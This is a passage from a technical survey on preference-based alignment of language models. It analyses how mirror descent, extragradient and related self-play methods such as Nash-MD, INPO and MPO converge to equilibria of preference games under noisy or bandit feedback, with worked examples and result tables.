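
over all triples, and s lies between a third of that value and the value itself.

Preferences can be transitive and still have s above zero. In the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward-based training assumes, the probability of winning is a sigmoid function of the difference in scores, and the sigmoid flattens as that difference grows. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, each response beats the next one down 73% of the time, and the best beats the worst 88% of the time instead of the 96% that adding the two margins would give. The triple's value is 0.081 and s is 0.027, about 7% of the largest margin. When the score differences are small, s shrinks with their cube.

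Koriyama and Liang then analyse a version of mirror descent in which the learner takes a magnetic step against an opponent who plays the exact best response in the regularized game. Their paper measures payoffs in units of β. In the notation used here, their theorem allows any η up to β/s² and guarantees that the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium is multiplied by at most 1/(1 + ηβ) at each step. This is the earlier mirror descent theorem with s in place of L.

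The exact best response is itself a kind of trial step, and an expensive one for a language model, but the sharper limit doesn't depend on it. In the previous section's formula for magnetic mirror descent, the error term is η(πₜ₊₁ − π_β)ᵀP(πₜ − πₜ₊₁). The entries of each difference sum to zero, so any additive part of P drops out and s can replace L in that proof as well. The same replacement works in the condition for the predictive update, which becomes η²s² ≤ 1 − ηβ. With β = 0.01 and the largest steps these conditions allow, the guaranteed cost of a millionfold reduction in the KL divergence is:

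| preferences | s | mirror descent, gradients | predictive update, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock-paper-scissors | 0.5 | 34,500 | 1,400 |
| Bradley-Terry with scores 0, 1, 2 | 0.027 | 110 | 76 |
| additive | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Extragradient's large advantage therefore comes from the cyclic part of the preferences. When preferences are nearly additive, extragradient gains little, provided that mirror descent takes the longer steps. To choose those steps, a developer has to know roughly how large s is, but s depends on the largest error over all triples of possible responses, which is hard to find by sampling. Koriyama and Liang acknowledge that computing s exactly may be difficult in practice.

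They also prove that if s is below β, the step-size term is unnecessary. Each player can switch to its best response in the regularized game, and each switch reduces the total variation distance to equilibrium to at most s/β times its previous value. For the Bradley-Terry example with β = 0.1, that factor is 0.27. In the limit of small s/β, the first step from the reference policy agrees with ordinary reward-based training that uses each response's average win rate against the reference as its reward. The second step adds the leading correction for the cyclic part, and later steps change only smaller terms.

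### Stronger penalties

What matters in both comparisons is the size of the interaction relative to the penalty, so raising β has much the same effect as making the preferences less cyclic. In the three-number example with L = 1, the gradients needed for a millionfold reduction in the squared error are:

| β | descent-ascent at its best step size | extragradient with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 2,800 |
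| 0.1 | 1,390 | 280 |
| 1 | 20 | 48 |

For small β, the ratio is about L/(2β). At β = L, extragradient needs more than twice as many gradients, and no other step size improves its result.

Another way to exploit this is to strengthen the penalty temporarily. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies self-play by ordinary policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters of a policy instead of its probabilities. Its proof of last-iterate convergence requires βm ≥ G², where G limits how fast the policy changes with its parameters and m measures how large the gradient must be when the policy is far from optimal. The condition arises because the best response moves whenever the policy does. Unlike mirror descent's ceiling on the step size, it cannot be met by taking smaller steps, but the paper says only that training may be unstable when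 it fails.

They address this with an outer loop that adds a second penalty, on the distance from the policy at the end of the previous round. This makes the game in each round more strongly regularized, while the original reference and β still determine the final equilibrium. They prove that this method has last-iterate convergence without the condition on β. Like the moving reference, it requires solving a sequence of games instead of computing a second gradient in every update.

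## What happens when gradients are noisy or only outcomes are observed?

Nearly all the convergence results so far assume exact gradients, but in practice a learner estimates payoffs from samples. Extragradient is unusually sensitive to errors in those estimates because its correction is the small change in the gradient between the starting point and the trial point. In the running rock-paper-scissors example, rock wins 45% of the time against the starting policy and 41.7% against the trial policy. If a learner estimates each figure from 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points on each and 7 on their difference, about twice the 3.3-point change it is trying to measure. That example uses η = 1. At η = 0.1 the change is about a tenth as large, so measuring it with the same relative precision takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

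### An error that smaller steps do not remove

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, work out the effect exactly for the game xy. They add random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the first player's gradient each time the player measures it. One extragradient update then gives

E[x′² + y′²] = (1 − η² + η⁴)·E[x² + y²] + (η² + η⁴)σ².

The first factor is the same as in the noiseless game. With a fixed step size η below 1, the expected squared distance from equilibrium converges to σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), the value at which the two sides are equal. This limit is 1.67σ² at η = 0.5 and still 1.0002σ² at η = 0.01.

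Smaller steps don't help because the inward pull and the added noise are both proportional to η². In a regularized game, the penalty contributes a pull proportional to ηβ. The floor is then about ησ²/(2β) when η is much smaller than β, and it does go to zero with the step size. (The convergence theorem for EGPO, which concerns regularized games, includes a noise term too.)

Shrinking the steps over time also fails. Each update with η below 1 moves the expected squared distance towards the current floor without crossing it, and the floor is never below σ². Larger steps don't reduce the distance at all. Players who start farther than σ from equilibrium therefore never get closer than σ in root mean square, whatever the step schedule. The average still converges at a rate of 1/√t in monotone games, according to an earlier proof cited by Hsieh and colleagues.

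### A long trial step and a short real one

The remedy of Hsieh and colleagues is to use separate sizes for the trial step (γ) and the real step (η), as the forward-looking best-response method does. With noise, the recursion becomes

E[x′² + y′²] = ((1 − γη)² + η²)·E[x² + y²] + (η² + γ²η²)σ².

The pull is now about 2γη, while the noise is still of order η². If γ stays fixed, reducing η lowers the floor in proportion. The table gives the floor for σ = 1 and the number of updates needed to shrink the excess above the floor by a factor of e.

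| trial step γ | real step η | floor on the expected squared distance | updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0002 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 100 |

Lengthening the trial step from 0.1 to 0.5 while shortening the real step from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the convergence speed unchanged and lowers the error floor by a factor of 80.

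Removing the floor entirely requires a real step η that shrinks over time. Hsieh and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges with probability 1 in every unconstrained monotone game with a Lipschitz gradient if the trial step γ and the real step η are small enough, the sum of γη over the run is infinite, and the sums of η² and γ²η are finite. Equal steps cannot meet these conditions, because the sum of η² would have to be both infinite and finite. In their simulation of the noisy game xy, equal steps of 1/t^0.6 kept cycling, while a trial step of 1/t^0.1 with a real step of 1/t^0.9 converged.

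The condition on γ²η is there because noise in the trial point biases the gradient when F is nonlinear. If F is linear, as in a matrix game, the errors at the trial point average out and γ can stay constant. The expected squared distance then shrinks like 1/t. In the noisy game xy with γ = 0.5 and η close to 2/t, it approaches 5σ²/t. For nonlinear games that satisfy an error bound, the guaranteed rate is only 1/t^(1/3).

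The longer trial step was necessary in an experiment on a matrix game with 50 variables per player, but it made little difference in a game with strong curvature of its own, where equal steps already converge at a rate of 1/t. These theorems cover only unconstrained strategies, so they don't directly apply to a softmax policy.

Optimistic updates also require a choice of which point to keep. OGDA normally outputs the point that corresponds to extragradient's trial point, and with a constant γ that point always contains fresh noise. Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that the base point, from which the real steps start, still converges. In their experiments, the base point converged but the trial point did not.

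### What larger batches cost

Averaging m samples in each gradient divides σ² by m and lowers the floor accordingly. With σ = 1 and equal steps, a root-mean-square distance of 0.01 requires at least 10,000 samples per gradient by the end of the run. Starting with small batches and enlarging them takes fewer samples overall, and Hsieh and colleagues cite a proof that extragradient converges this way in a wide class of problems. Tiapkin and colleagues also use growing batches in their self-play policy gradient.

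For the noisy game xy, starting at distance 1, the recursion gives the cost of each approach:

| method | updates | samples |
|---|---|---|
| η = γ = 0.5, batches that start at 3 or 4 samples and grow by 10% per update | 94 | 640,000 |
| γ = 0.5, η close to 2/t, one sample per gradient | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Growing batches take over six times as many samples but about 1/500 as many updates. Training with them may well finish sooner, because a developer can process the samples in a batch in parallel but has to run the updates one after another.

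Another option is to use the same sample for both gradients, which Hsieh and colleagues report helped in earlier experiments with generative adversarial networks. This makes the difference between the gradients more accurate, but it does not change the floor in the noisy game xy because the noise in the real step remains. It should help more when each sample defines a slightly different game with the same equilibrium.

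In variance reduction, the learner periodically computes the gradient on the whole dataset at a saved copy of its parameters and uses it to correct small-batch estimates at nearby parameters. An extragradient version converges linearly in strongly monotone games, but it requires full passes over the data and storage for the saved copy. The dataset must also be fixed and finite, which is true of a fixed set of prompts but not of responses sampled from a changing policy.

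### Seeing only the outcome of one action

So far the learner has received some estimate of every action's payoff. With bandit feedback, it samples one action and sees only that action's payoff. The standard estimate divides the observed loss by the action's probability and sets the losses of all other actions to zero. This is correct on average, but its variance grows without limit as the probability goes to zero. If a player incurs a loss of 1 with an action it plays 0.1% of the time, the estimated loss is 1,000.

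When players observe only outcomes, standard bandit algorithms still have regret of order √T, so the duality gap of the average policies shrinks like t^(−1/2), as it does for mirror descent with exact payoffs. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Harder Path* that the last iterate must converge more slowly if the players are uncoupled, meaning that they don't communicate and neither sees the other's actions.

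The proof uses a matrix game in which the first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column. Each entry is the probability that the first player loses, and ε is a small number that may be positive or negative.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In equilibrium, the second player plays each column half the time, whatever ε is. The first player should play top 59% of the time if ε = 0.05 and 43% of the time if ε = −0.05, so it has to learn the sign of ε.

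Suppose the second player chooses left with probability 1/2 + δ. Top then loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε, which differs by 4δε between the two possible games. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds. If the second player plays its equilibrium strategy, δ is zero and the first player learns nothing about which game is being played.

The rates follow from how large δ can be. If both players must reach a gap of f by round T, then δ and ε can each be at most about f.

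- If the second player could keep δ at 1/2 throughout, T would only have to be about 1/f², which gives the usual t^(−1/2).
- If the gap must be small with high probability in every round, δ is at most about f. Then T must be about 1/f⁴, and the rate is t^(−1/4).
- If only the expected gap must be small, the second player can play left every time in a fraction f of the rounds and its equilibrium policy in the rest. The occasional large deviations are more informative than constant small ones, so T is about 1/f³ and the rate is t^(−1/3).

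Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate, 100 million at the second and a million at the third.

### Reaching the lower bound

Earlier uncoupled methods guaranteed convergence rates of only t^(−1/8) and then t^(−1/5) with high probability. Fiegel and colleagues match the lower bounds by having both players explore in the same rounds. The players run an ordinary bandit algorithm in those rounds and play its current average policy in all others. This requires a shared random seed and uses the average policy that last-iterate methods are meant to avoid.

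The second method is mirror descent on a game regularized with strength β. After T rounds, the policy is within about 1/(β√T) of the regularized equilibrium, and that equilibrium has a gap of order β in the original game. Setting β ≈ T^(−1/4) balances the two errors and gives a gap of order T^(−1/4). But the player has to fix T in advance, and the guarantee holds only near the end of the run.

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. It replaces the KL divergence with the Bregman divergence of the log-barrier, −Σ log π(y), which makes the updates far less sensitive to extreme estimates. With η = 0.1, one loss on the earlier action with probability 0.1% makes multiplicative weights multiply that probability by e^(−100), while the log-barrier update reduces it by about 9% (before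 rescaling in both cases). With this change and a slowly shrinking penalty, the gap is of order t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, in every round with high probability.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same rate when players choose from general convex sets. In that setting, players observe the exact payoff of the mixed strategies instead of the outcome of sampled actions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

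### What changes when players see each other's actions

If the first player in the two-by-two game can see which column its opponent chose, it can look only at the rounds that ended in top and left, where it loses with probability 2/3 − ε or 2/3 + ε. These probabilities differ by 2ε however close δ is to zero, so about 1/ε² rounds are enough to learn the sign.

Turning this into a good algorithm is difficult, and an obvious approach again gives a rate of only t^(−1/4). The approach is to estimate the payoff table, play the equilibrium of the estimate, and explore at random with probability q. Two rare actions are played together only when both players explore, which happens with probability q², so the estimation error for such a pair is about 1/(q√t). Exploration adds about q to the error, and the best balance between the two terms is at q ≈ t^(−1/4), which gives the stated rate.

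*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a learner can't stop testing bad actions. Its example can be read as a preference game in which response A always beats B and ties with C, while B and C are almost evenly matched. Whether C is as safe as A depends on whether B beats C slightly more than half the time. The learner can find that out only by continuing to sample B, even though B always loses to A.

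Their algorithm works in phases that double in length. In each phase, the players keep their policies fixed and average the outcomes for every pair of actions. They then solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty and play the solution in the next phase. The penalty gives every action a positive probability. It also makes the estimated gain from switching to an action smaller the rarer that action is, which compensates for the larger estimation error of rare actions. With d actions per player, the gap is of order d²/√t with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, so the last iterate converges at the same t^(−1/2) rate as the average. On two security games with 21 to 61 actions per player, the algorithm had a smaller gap than five alternatives over 10 million rounds.

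*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves the bound to √(d/t), again up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because a game in which the opponent's choice has no effect is an ordinary bandit problem with the same lower bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.1 with 100 actions now takes 10,000 rounds instead of 10 billion.

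However, the constants are large. With two actions per player, 95% confidence and the stated parameters, the first phase lasts at least 4.8 million rounds and guarantees only that the gap is below 1. The method also gets its last-iterate guarantee by playing a weighted average of the policies of hidden auxiliary learners, which again raises the problem of averaging neural networks.

### The connection to preference learning

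When a judge compares two responses from a language model, the developer knows both responses and sees one noisy outcome. This is bandit feedback with observed actions, as both Hait and colleagues and Zhang point out, so the t^(−1/4) barrier for uncoupled players doesn't apply. To converge faster than that barrier allows, the learner has to use the identity of the opposing response, not just whether a response won or lost.

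Even the faster rate has little direct application to language models, because with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses, √(d/t) is too large to be useful for any feasible number of comparisons. Learning has to rely on similar responses having similar win rates, which the theorems do not assume.

Developers who train offline also have more freedom than the players in these papers. The bandit results require the policy played in every round to be good, which suits a system that learns while serving users. Offline, a developer can sample bad responses freely, collect several opposing responses for each one, and judge them all before updating. Only the final policy has to be good, so exploring largely stops conflicting with playing well, but each gradient is still noisy.

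## How is mirror descent used to find equilibria of human preferences over language-model outputs?

Developers usually turn human comparisons into one score per response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to assign each response y a score r(y), and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its starting point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ equal r(y) − r(y′).

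Munos and colleagues proposed replacing the score with a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. The developer then looks for an equilibrium of the resulting preference game. Most methods for finding this equilibrium are versions of mirror descent.

### What a score cannot represent

No set of scores can represent a cycle in which each response beats the next. The difference in scores between each response and the next would have to be positive, but these differences add up to zero around any cycle.

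The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a variant of Munos and colleagues' three-group cycle in which each person ranks all three responses. One person ranks them C, A, B from best to worst, another B, C, A, and a third A, B, C, so one two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A.

The scores a Bradley-Terry model learns from these people depend on which pairs they compare. If they make all three comparisons equally often, every response gets the same score. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but A wins only a third of those comparisons. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is much less sensitive to the mix of training pairs, because it takes both responses as input and does not have to infer one comparison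 from others.

They also argue that an equilibrium represents a divided population better. In their example of three groups, each with a strict preference on only one pair, if the group that prefers A to B shrinks to 32% of the population and the other two have 34% each, Bradley-Terry scores rank B highest. A model that maximizes the score then always answers B, even though A beats B 66% of the time. If the same group were slightly larger than the others, the model would always answer A. The equilibrium barely changes with these shifts in group size, and in the 32% case it gives A and B 34% each and C 32%.

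Even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, a policy with a higher average score can lose to another policy more often than it wins. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, and another's score 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The second policy averages 1.5 but wins only 48% of comparisons against the first. This matters only when something, such as a KL penalty, stops the policy from always choosing the best response.

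### Are there enough cycles to matter?

The argument that human preferences contain cycles relies mainly on constructed examples like these and on older research into human choice. Munos and colleagues say that whether individuals have cyclic preferences has long been debated.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often preferences are cyclic when the judge is PairRM, a ranking model that reads two responses together. On real model outputs, 1.4% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected if every comparison were a coin toss. The closest Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's win probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average.

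These figures support the objection that cycles are too rare and too weak to justify solving a game. If the three best responses to a prompt form a cycle in which each beats the next 53% of the time, a policy that always gives the same one of them has a duality gap of only 0.06. If one response beats all others, the equilibrium of the unregularized game is to give it every time, and maximizing a Bradley-Terry score would normally lead to the same policy.

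The average rate may understate the problem, though. The fit's mean error was 0.384 in log-odds, or about 9.5 percentage points for two evenly matched responses. Since the mean error in probability was only 3.1 points, many of the comparisons must have been lopsided. Cycles are more likely among responses of similar quality, which a well-trained model has to choose between. A rate for one model judge is also weak evidence about a divided population of people.

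Weak cycles raise a second difficulty, which Ahmed and colleagues call fragile consensus. Suppose A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The equilibrium puts 47.6% probability on each of A and B and 4.8% on C. If the true win rate of A over B is 47% instead, B beats both A and C, and the equilibrium is to play B every time. The equilibrium therefore changes smoothly with the population only as long as no majority changes sides. The error in the estimated win rate does little harm to the model's win rate, since the old mixture has a gap of about 0.06 in the corrected game, but the estimated mixture gives almost no reliable information about how often the model should answer A.

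### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, pits the policy against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy. With penalty strength β, the mixture and the update are

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) · exp(η(Pπ̃ₜ)(y)).

The mixture serves as both the opponent and the starting point, and this makes the proof short. Applying Hoeffding's lemma to the second line, as in the analysis of plain mirror descent, gives

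KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_β, π̃ₜ) − η(π_βᵀPπ̃ₜ − 1/2) + η²/8,

where π_β is the regularized equilibrium. The definition of the mixture gives

KL(π_β, π̃ₜ) ≤ (1 − ηβ)KL(π_β, πₜ) + ηβ[KL(π_β, π_ref) − KL(π̃ₜ, π_ref)].

Because π̃ₜ cannot gain against π_β in the regularized game, β times the bracket is at most π_βᵀPπ̃ₜ − 1/2. The two terms therefore cancel or do better, leaving

KL(π_β, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ)KL(π_β, πₜ) + η²/8.

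The last iterate approaches the regularized equilibrium until the divergence is at most about η/(8β). Getting closer requires a smaller η and proportionally more steps, so the divergence after T steps is of order 1/T. For β = 0.1 and an initial divergence of 1, this bound guarantees a final divergence of 0.01 after about 13,000 steps, compared with about 120 steps under the theorem for magnetic mirror descent.

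Part of the remaining error is real. Substituting one line of the update into the other shows that the mixtures π̃ₜ follow magnetic mirror descent with step size η and penalty β/(1 − ηβ). If η is fixed and small enough for the magnetic mirror descent theorem to apply, the mixtures converge linearly to the equilibrium for that slightly stronger penalty, and πₜ converges to the best regularized reply to that equilibrium. At β = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the mixtures converge to the equilibrium for a penalty of 0.104. Nash-MD can therefore take much larger steps than its bound suggests, if the developer accepts a small bias.

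The theorem covers the final policy, but only when the policy is a table of probabilities. For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient version. It samples y from the current policy and y′ from the opponent, and follows

∇log π(y) · (P(y, y′) − 1/2 − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))).

Sampling from the exact mixture would require normalizing over all possible responses, so the practical version, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it, mixes the two models' next-token probabilities and samples one token at a time. This produces a different distribution over whole responses. The mixing weight is also no longer set to ηβ but can be chosen freely, from 0 for pure self-play to 1 for a fixed opponent.

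Zeng and colleagues report that in the summarization experiment, one Nash-MD variant won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary RLHF, as judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large. This shows that the method can compete with RLHF, but a win rate against one opponent does not measure the duality gap.

### SPO and SPPO

Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimization and the similarly named SPPO both use plain multiplicative weights in the original game. SPPO approximates the update for a network by sampling responses, estimating each one's win rate against the current policy, and fitting the change in its log probability to that win rate.

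Both guarantees apply to the average of all policies, but developers deploy a single network. Good benchmark results are therefore consistent with the theory but are not evidence for its guarantee.

### Turning self-play into a squared loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of winning and losing responses, without reinforcement learning. For a pair (y, y′), let

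h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The loss is (h(winner, loser) − 1/(2β))², averaged over a fixed dataset. Its minimizer is the best regularized reply to the policy that produced the data, but this reply may still lose to some other policy. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead draw both responses from the current policy. They prove that the expected gradient of this online loss points in the same direction as the gradient of regularized self-play.

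To see why, average the loss over the random outcome of one comparison. Response y wins with probability P(y, y′), so the expected loss is

h² − 2h(P(y, y′) − 1/2)/β + a constant.

Its derivative with respect to h is 2[h − (P(y, y′) − 1/2)/β]. Differentiating h produces ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′). Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both factors, so the two halves contribute equally on average. Averaging over y′ then leaves

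4 · E[∇log π(y) · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (Pπ)(y)/β)],

because terms that are the same for every y average to zero. This is −4/β times the gradient of the policy's regularized payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Descending the squared loss therefore means ascending the self-play payoff. With one logit per response, the gradient vanishes only when the logits satisfy the equation for the regularized equilibrium.

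Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this type, has a different solution from the regularized equilibrium, even when sampled online. Suppose there are two responses, people prefer one to the other 70% of the time, β is 0.1 and the reference policy is uniform. The regularized equilibrium gives the preferred response a probability of 88%, while the solution of online DPO gives it 99.98%. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two responses, the solutions agree only if people prefer neither response.

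Their results identify where online IPO stops and which way it moves, but do not prove that it converges to that point. The gradient step also differs from a mirror descent step, which changes each logit in proportion to the response's advantage, because the ordinary gradient also multiplies that change by the response's probability. Tiapkin and colleagues' convergence theorem for self-play policy gradient is closer to this case, but it requires a sufficiently strong penalty.

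Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples both responses from Nash-MD's mixture. Online IPO and IPO-MD update on both responses in each pair, which can reduce gradient noise, while Nash-MD updates only on y.

### INPO

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), or INPO, uses a squared loss to carry out a full mirror descent step. In each iteration, the current policy πₜ generates pairs of responses and a judge labels the winners. The next policy minimizes (hₜ(winner, loser) − η/2)², with η the step size as defined here and

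hₜ(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − (1 − ηβ)log(πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)) − ηβ log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)).

Minimizing this loss amounts to fitting the table of win rates by differences between one number per response. When both responses come from πₜ, the least-squares choice for y is its average win rate against πₜ, up to a constant. The exact minimizer therefore has logits

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + ηPπₜ.

The learner doesn't need to estimate win rates explicitly, and it samples only from its current model, whereas Nash-MD samples from a mixture.

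INPO's theorem gives an error of order 1/T for the last iterate in the regularized game, assuming the policy never moves too far from the reference. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption and that it is not straightforward to satisfy. The assumption appears unnecessary for exact updates over a table of probabilities. The logit formula above is magnetic mirror descent with step size η/(1 − ηβ), so the magnetic theorem already gives linear convergence when that step size is at most 4β. The probability ratios also stay within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference. Neither argument applies to the policy a developer deploys, which is a network that minimizes the loss only approximately.

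### MPO and COMAL

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, is designed to reach the equilibrium of the original game by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy. COMAL updates its reference policy in the same way.

MPO's practical algorithm differs from the one in its convergence proof. It draws the competing response from the reference policy and replaces the opponent and the reference together at the end of each round. Within a round, the policy therefore trains against a frozen opponent instead of a copy of itself. If a round runs to completion, its result is

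πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) · exp((Pπₖ)(y)/β).

The convergence proof needs Pπₖ₊₁ in the exponent. With Pπₖ, this is plain multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/β, which moves away from a mixed equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.2, starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the KL divergence from the uniform equilibrium develops as follows:

| completed rounds | KL divergence with a frozen opponent |
|---|---|
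| 0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.85 |

If each round used self-play, the divergence would fall in every round. Shorter rounds would act like smaller multiplicative-weights steps, so the iterates would spiral outward more slowly. The theorem therefore does not cover the model that MPO trains, even if MPO's optimization were perfect.

The reported results are still good. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, for three rounds on prompts about safety, with β = 0.2. A separate model scored the responses for harmfulness, so lower scores are safer. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged the responses compared with the starting model's.

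| model | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | HH-Harmless prompts | wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 52% / 22% / 27% |
| round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 70% / 11% / 19% |
| round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 80% / 10% / 11% |
| same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30% / 16% / 54% |

Updating the opponent clearly helped, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to it. Keeping only the reference fixed also gave worse results. But they chose to test on safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, and such preferences should contain few cycles. Without cycles, multiplicative weights also improves steadily, so the experiment does not test the property that distinguishes MPO in theory.

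Gains in general ability were smaller. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average on six standard benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0. On another benchmark, MixEval-Hard, MPO beat both PPO and an iterative form of DPO trained from the same starting model.

### Exact updates and a few gradient steps

Zhou and colleagues compare the guarantees of most of these methods in a table. It also includes ONPO, which adds an optimistic forecast to mirror descent (*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, 2025). With each method, the developer deploys one network, usually the last one trained.

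| method | game | policy covered by the theorem | guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | regularized | last | error of order 1/T |
| SPO, SPPO | original | average | gap ε after about 1/ε² updates |
| ONPO | original | average | gap ε after about 1/ε updates |
| INPO | regularized | last, if it stays near the reference | error of order 1/T |
| MPO | original | last | converges eventually, no overall rate |

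For most of these methods, each update in the theory requires solving an optimization problem, such as finding the policy that minimizes INPO's loss. Training takes a few gradient steps on each problem (four in MPO) before moving to the next. Zhou and colleagues call this nested optimization and warn that the errors accumulate over the run.

Stopping early would do little harm if every logit covered the same fraction of the distance to its target. In INPO's case, covering a quarter of the distance has the same effect as an exact update with a quarter of the step size. But the gradient does not treat responses equally. With one logit per response, the derivative of INPO's loss with respect to the logit of y starts out as

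4πₜ(y) · (current value − target value),

apart from a constant common to all logits. Choose a learning rate at which a response with probability 0.5 covers half its distance in one gradient step. After four steps, it has covered about 94%. A response with probability 0.001 has covered about 0.4%.

This is a particular problem when preferences are cyclic, because convergence then depends on rare responses becoming more probable again once they are good replies. The exact update raises their probability at a rate set by their payoffs, while the truncated update barely changes it. Neural networks add another source of error, since a gradient step that changes the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others that depend on the same parameters.

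The regularized equilibrium π_β is still a stationary point of the truncated INPO update, because when πₜ equals π_β, the target equals the current policy and the expected gradient is zero. However, the theorem no longer guarantees that training reaches π_β. Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner problem by rewriting each update as a single gradient step on a variant of the online IPO loss.

Implementation choices that are equivalent in theory can also have large effects. Wang and colleagues tested a version of MPO that puts the KL penalty into the reward instead of the loss. After three rounds, its harm score on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts was −4.81, compared with −11.38 for the standard version. The two runs also used different penalty strengths, 0.02 and 0.2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving the penalty.

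### Learning with uncertain preferences

All of these guarantees assume that the preference table P is known, but developers estimate it from limited data. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study how many comparisons a learner needs if similar responses have similar win rates. They describe each response by d features and let an unknown d × d matrix determine the win rates, which still allows cyclic preferences. In each round, the learner estimates the matrix, solves the estimated regularized game and collects another comparison.

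The duality gap in the regularized game is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. The matrix is antisymmetric, so an error in it does not change a policy's payoff against itself. The error affects the gap only to the extent that an opponent's best reply differs from the policy, and the penalty keeps that difference small when the gap is small.

If the features vary enough, the sum of the gaps over T rounds grows only like (log T)². The bound is also proportional to d⁴/β, so it is useful only when the feature descriptions are short and the penalty is not too weak. It applies to every policy the learner plays, but the learner must solve the estimated game exactly every time. The result is about how much data the learner must collect and doesn't show how a language model would compute the equilibrium.

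Ahmed and colleagues instead look for a policy that does well even if the estimated preferences are somewhat wrong. An adversary may change the win rates as long as the total change, measured by KL divergence, stays below a limit ρ. The game has four players: the policy, a competing policy, the adversary that changes the preferences, and a multiplier that sets how heavily those changes are penalized. All four use optimistic mirror descent.

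The theorem bounds how far the average policy's worst-case value is from the best possible. The bound is a term of order 1/√T plus a term that does not shrink as T grows, which the theorem's conditions force to be at least ρ/(4β). In the experiments with small games, β was 0.05 and one of the budgets was 0.2, which makes the second term at least 1. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing at those settings. A stronger assumption removes this term.

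The theorem does not cover the training method used in those experiments, which solves the adversary's problem exactly. With a budget of 0.2, the method raised the worst-case value on all 60 test games, by 0.031 on average, and closed 96% of the gap between the ordinary equilibrium policy and the best robust one. But the extra caution made policies trained for large changes do worse than the ordinary equilibrium policy when the actual changes were small.

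Ahmed and colleagues trained a robust 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model to summarize posts, with PairRM as the training judge. They compared it with a Nash-MD model under three outside judges and two budgets. The robust model won between 57.7% and 73.2% of comparisons in five of the six cases and 49.2% in the sixth. The gains suggest that robust training transfers better to judges not used in training, but Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments verifies the guarantee.

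## Do extragradient updates find better language-model policies?

Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, adapts the predictive update to language models. In a form that makes the two steps easy to compare, it is

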